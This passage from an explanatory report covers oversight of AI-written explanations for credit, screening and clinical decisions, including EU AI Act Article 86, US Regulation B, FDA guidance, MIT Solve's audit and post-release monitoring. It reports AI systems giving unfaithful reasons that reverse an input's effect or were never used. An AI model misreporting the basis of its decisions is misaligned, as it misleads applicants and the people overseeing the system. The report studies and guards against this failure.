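| Release the text | The highest plausible rate is within every limit, and the trial shows no harmful rise in reliance on wrong predictions | Some errors still reach readers |
| Have a person approve each text | There are few texts, and the reviewer has the source and time to use it | Reviewers may approve texts out of habit |
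| Use fixed text when a check fails | The checker catches most serious errors | The errors it misses still go out |
| Show the prediction alone | The text makes decisions worse, or nobody can check it | Readers get no reasons, which the law may require |

A bank can choose different options for different cases. Suppose reviewers find four serious errors in 3,000 letters. The measured rate is 0.13%, but the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, so the letters fail the 0.1% limit. If all four errors reverse the effect of a "critical" credit history, the bank could have a program write the letters involving such histories from the SHAP table and let the language model write the rest. It would then need to check a new sample of the letters the model still writes.

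Human review takes less time when reviewers read only the letters that a checker flags. At three minutes each, reading all 20,000 letters takes 1,000 hours a year, while reading the 8% that are flagged takes 80. Reviewers who see mostly sound letters may stop looking carefully, so the bank should include some letters with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

The bank should also compare how often each social group receives the fixed text, which is less detailed. If the checker flags letters about certain credit histories more often, and those histories are more common in one group, more of that group's letters will be replaced with fixed text.

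The last option is more practical for loan officers, who can open the file, than for refused applicants, who would have nothing to act on. A bank can also give officers and applicants different texts, since it may have good evidence for one and none for the other.

### MIT Solve's rejection letters

MIT Solve, whose evaluators took part in the earlier experiment on written rationales, had to decide whether to show such rationales to applicants. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a screening tool that the organisation built with researchers from Harvard and the University of Washington. The tool estimated each application's chance of advancing and sorted applications into pass, fail and "to review". Staff then audited 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed.

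Staff agreed with 70 of the 80 decisions. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff would have failed, which is the safer mistake at this stage. In the other two, the tool had failed an application that staff had passed. When staff reviewed those two again, they agreed with the tool on one and decided that the other would not have reached the semifinals anyway.

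The tool's reasons were much worse. Staff considered at least one of its "failure reasons" incorrect in 53% of the applications that both the tool and people rejected. The incorrect reasons were most often about how the idea fitted the challenge or used technology. Staff judged 63% of the longer written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. MIT Solve concluded that it was not ready to use the rationales as feedback.

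That was a sensible decision, because at 63%, more than a third of rejected applicants would have received a text that staff considered unfit to send. The article doesn't give the number of rejections, but even with 80 rejections the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 74%, which is far from any reasonable limit.

If both percentages describe the same rejections, staff approved the written rationale in at least 16% of them even though the tool had selected a wrong reason. A broadly worded paragraph may have seemed fair where a specific reason was plainly wrong. Staff also judged whether the reasons fitted the application, and a reason can fit without having influenced the tool.

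MIT Solve could still use the rationales as drafts for staff to correct. This would save time only if finding and fixing the bad ones took less time than writing short reasons from scratch.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

Loan applicants and job candidates may have a legal right to an explanation, which limits a developer's choice among the four options. In the European Union, that right comes from Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission publishes the current wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's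 role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Annex III includes credit scoring, education and employment, but Article 86 excludes systems in the annex's second category.

The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, regardless of who built it. A letter that lists the three main inputs meets only part of this duty, because the applicant is also entitled to know the system's role in the decision, for instance whether a loan officer reviewed the score or simply accepted it.

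The right in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed many high-risk duties, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until December 2, 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the delay doesn't cover. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended clause on dates, still gives August 2, 2026 as the general date, as does the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank.

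In practice the position is less clear, for two reasons. First, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the part of Chapter III that classifies systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. Second, under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if those systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Read literally, that would exempt a bank's existing scoring system from Article 86 until the bank redesigns it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

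A bank would be unwise to rely on either argument. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contains an equivalent right, and a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc suggests that Article 86 may add little to it in practice. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

A fluent but unfaithful explanation would probably not satisfy Article 86, although a bank might argue that a readable letter is enough because the article doesn't use the word "accurate". A letter that reverses the effect of an applicant's credit history misstates one of the main elements of the decision. The Act's introductory text, reproduced by Springlex, says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, by the European consumer organisation BEUC (2026), also says people must be able to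 use the explanation to challenge a decision. Applicants can't do that effectively if the letter gives reasons the bank never used.

A bank needs sensitive data to check whether its letters treat ethnic groups or people with illnesses differently. The new Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, allows the bank to use such data in exceptional cases, if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The bank must protect the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

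### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have a more precise duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge, says in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that the lender must state the principal reasons and that these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". According to the CFPB, such notices help prevent discrimination and allow people to improve their credit or have mistakes corrected.

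The duty to give reasons for a refusal still applies, even though the CFPB has archived its 2023 circular and, on May 12, 2025, withdrew an earlier one on complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The circulars only interpreted the law and the regulation, so withdrawing them doesn't repeal the underlying rule. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes that took effect on July 21, 2026, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal.

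*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes Circular 2026-03, dated May 5, 2026, which holds lenders responsible for giving accurate reasons for adverse actions even if they use machine learning. Its number and subject closely match those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so a lender should find the CFPB's own text before citing it. The duty in Regulation B applies with or without the new circular.

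An unfaithful explanation fails this test, however well it reads. If the scoring model counted the "critical" history in the applicant's favour, a letter that gives that history as a reason for refusal doesn't accurately describe what the lender scored. A true statement about the applicant also fails if it played no part in the decision. Self-explanations are therefore risky for lenders, who have no reliable way to show that the stated reasons were the real ones.

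The standard also limits the fixed text that a lender can use as a fallback. "Your score was too low" is true but not specific. A program would have to insert the main entries from the table of reasons, and the lender would still need to know that the table describes the scoring model correctly.

One of the 2026 changes removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its unequal results between groups. A lender whose language model reverses the same input for everyone, and so misinforms more women than men, may therefore face less risk under federal discrimination rules. Each false letter would still break the rule requiring accurate reasons.

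### American guidance on clinical tools

For clinical tools, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out when software counts as a medical device and comes under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator of drugs and devices. The version of January 29, 2026 replaced one that the agency had issued three weeks earlier. The guidance itself isn't binding, but the four criteria in it come from a statute. Software escapes device status only if it meets all four:

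1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results, records and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

For some tools, the quality of the explanation doesn't affect the answer to this question. A program that assesses photographs of moles fails the first criterion, even if the user took them with a phone, because the FDA counts any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image. A tool that gives recommendations to patients fails the third. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because a doctor probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

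The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One of its examples is a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The amoxicillin tool described earlier might fit that example if it read the radiologist's report, but not if it analysed the X-ray.

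To meet the fourth criterion, a developer needs to provide more than a paragraph of reasons. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. It also recommends that the software show relevant information and known gaps for each patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values. This advice is consistent with the finding that explanations made readers less likely to notice a forecast based on corrupted data. The agency advises developers to put the most important information first to avoid overloading the doctor, and says some will need usability tests to check whether their design works.

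On a natural reading, an unfaithful explanation would not satisfy the fourth criterion, because a doctor who checks an invented argument is not reviewing the basis for the recommendation. The guidance doesn't set a separate accuracy standard for explanations, so a developer could mistake a convincing paragraph for compliance. Software that fails the criterion would be a device, and the FDA's device rules would apply unless the agency chose not to enforce them. The FDA also warns of over-reliance, which it calls automation bias.

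### What to log and sample after release

After release, a developer needs to be able to reconstruct any explanation that a user disputes. For each one, a bank should keep:

- the text that the user saw, with the date
- the versions of the language model, prompt and scoring model
- the input data, the prediction, the risk limit and the table of reasons
- the checker's result, any correction, and whether the user received fixed text
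- what the user did next, such as overruling the prediction or disputing the letter
- the eventual outcome, where the bank learns it.

The bank has to save the original table of reasons, because recalculating it later with a different comparison group could give different values. Liput likewise advises lenders to document how they turn a model's output into the reasons consumers read, so that someone else can check the reasoning.

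Complaints are a poor way to find errors, because applicants can't tell when a letter contains a sign error. The bank therefore needs a regular random sample that includes letters the checker passed, since those contain the errors it missed. The bank should also add letters from small groups and cases where the prediction later proved wrong.

Suppose reviewers read 100 letters a month. If the rate of serious errors rises to 2%, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one in the first month. At 1% the chance is 63%, and at 0.1% about 10%. A year of clean samples would support a limit of 0.25%, but only if the system had not changed during that year.

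The checker's results give a faster signal. If it normally flags 80 of every 1,000 letters, chance alone will usually keep the number between about 63 and 97. A rise to 110 suggests that something has changed, such as the language model or the mix of applicants. A sudden fall is also worth investigating, because the checker may have stopped working. Running the same 200 old files through the system every week can help separate these causes. If the texts for those files change, the cause is in the system, not the new applications.

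The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems in the EU to monitor them after release. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template. A bank can decide before then what would make it switch from AI-written explanations to fixed text, and who can authorize the switch on a weekend.

When reviewers find a serious error, the bank can use the log to look for similar ones. For example, if one letter reversed the effect of a "critical" credit history, the bank can search for every applicant with that entry who received a letter from the same version of the system, check those letters, and send corrections to the people it misinformed.
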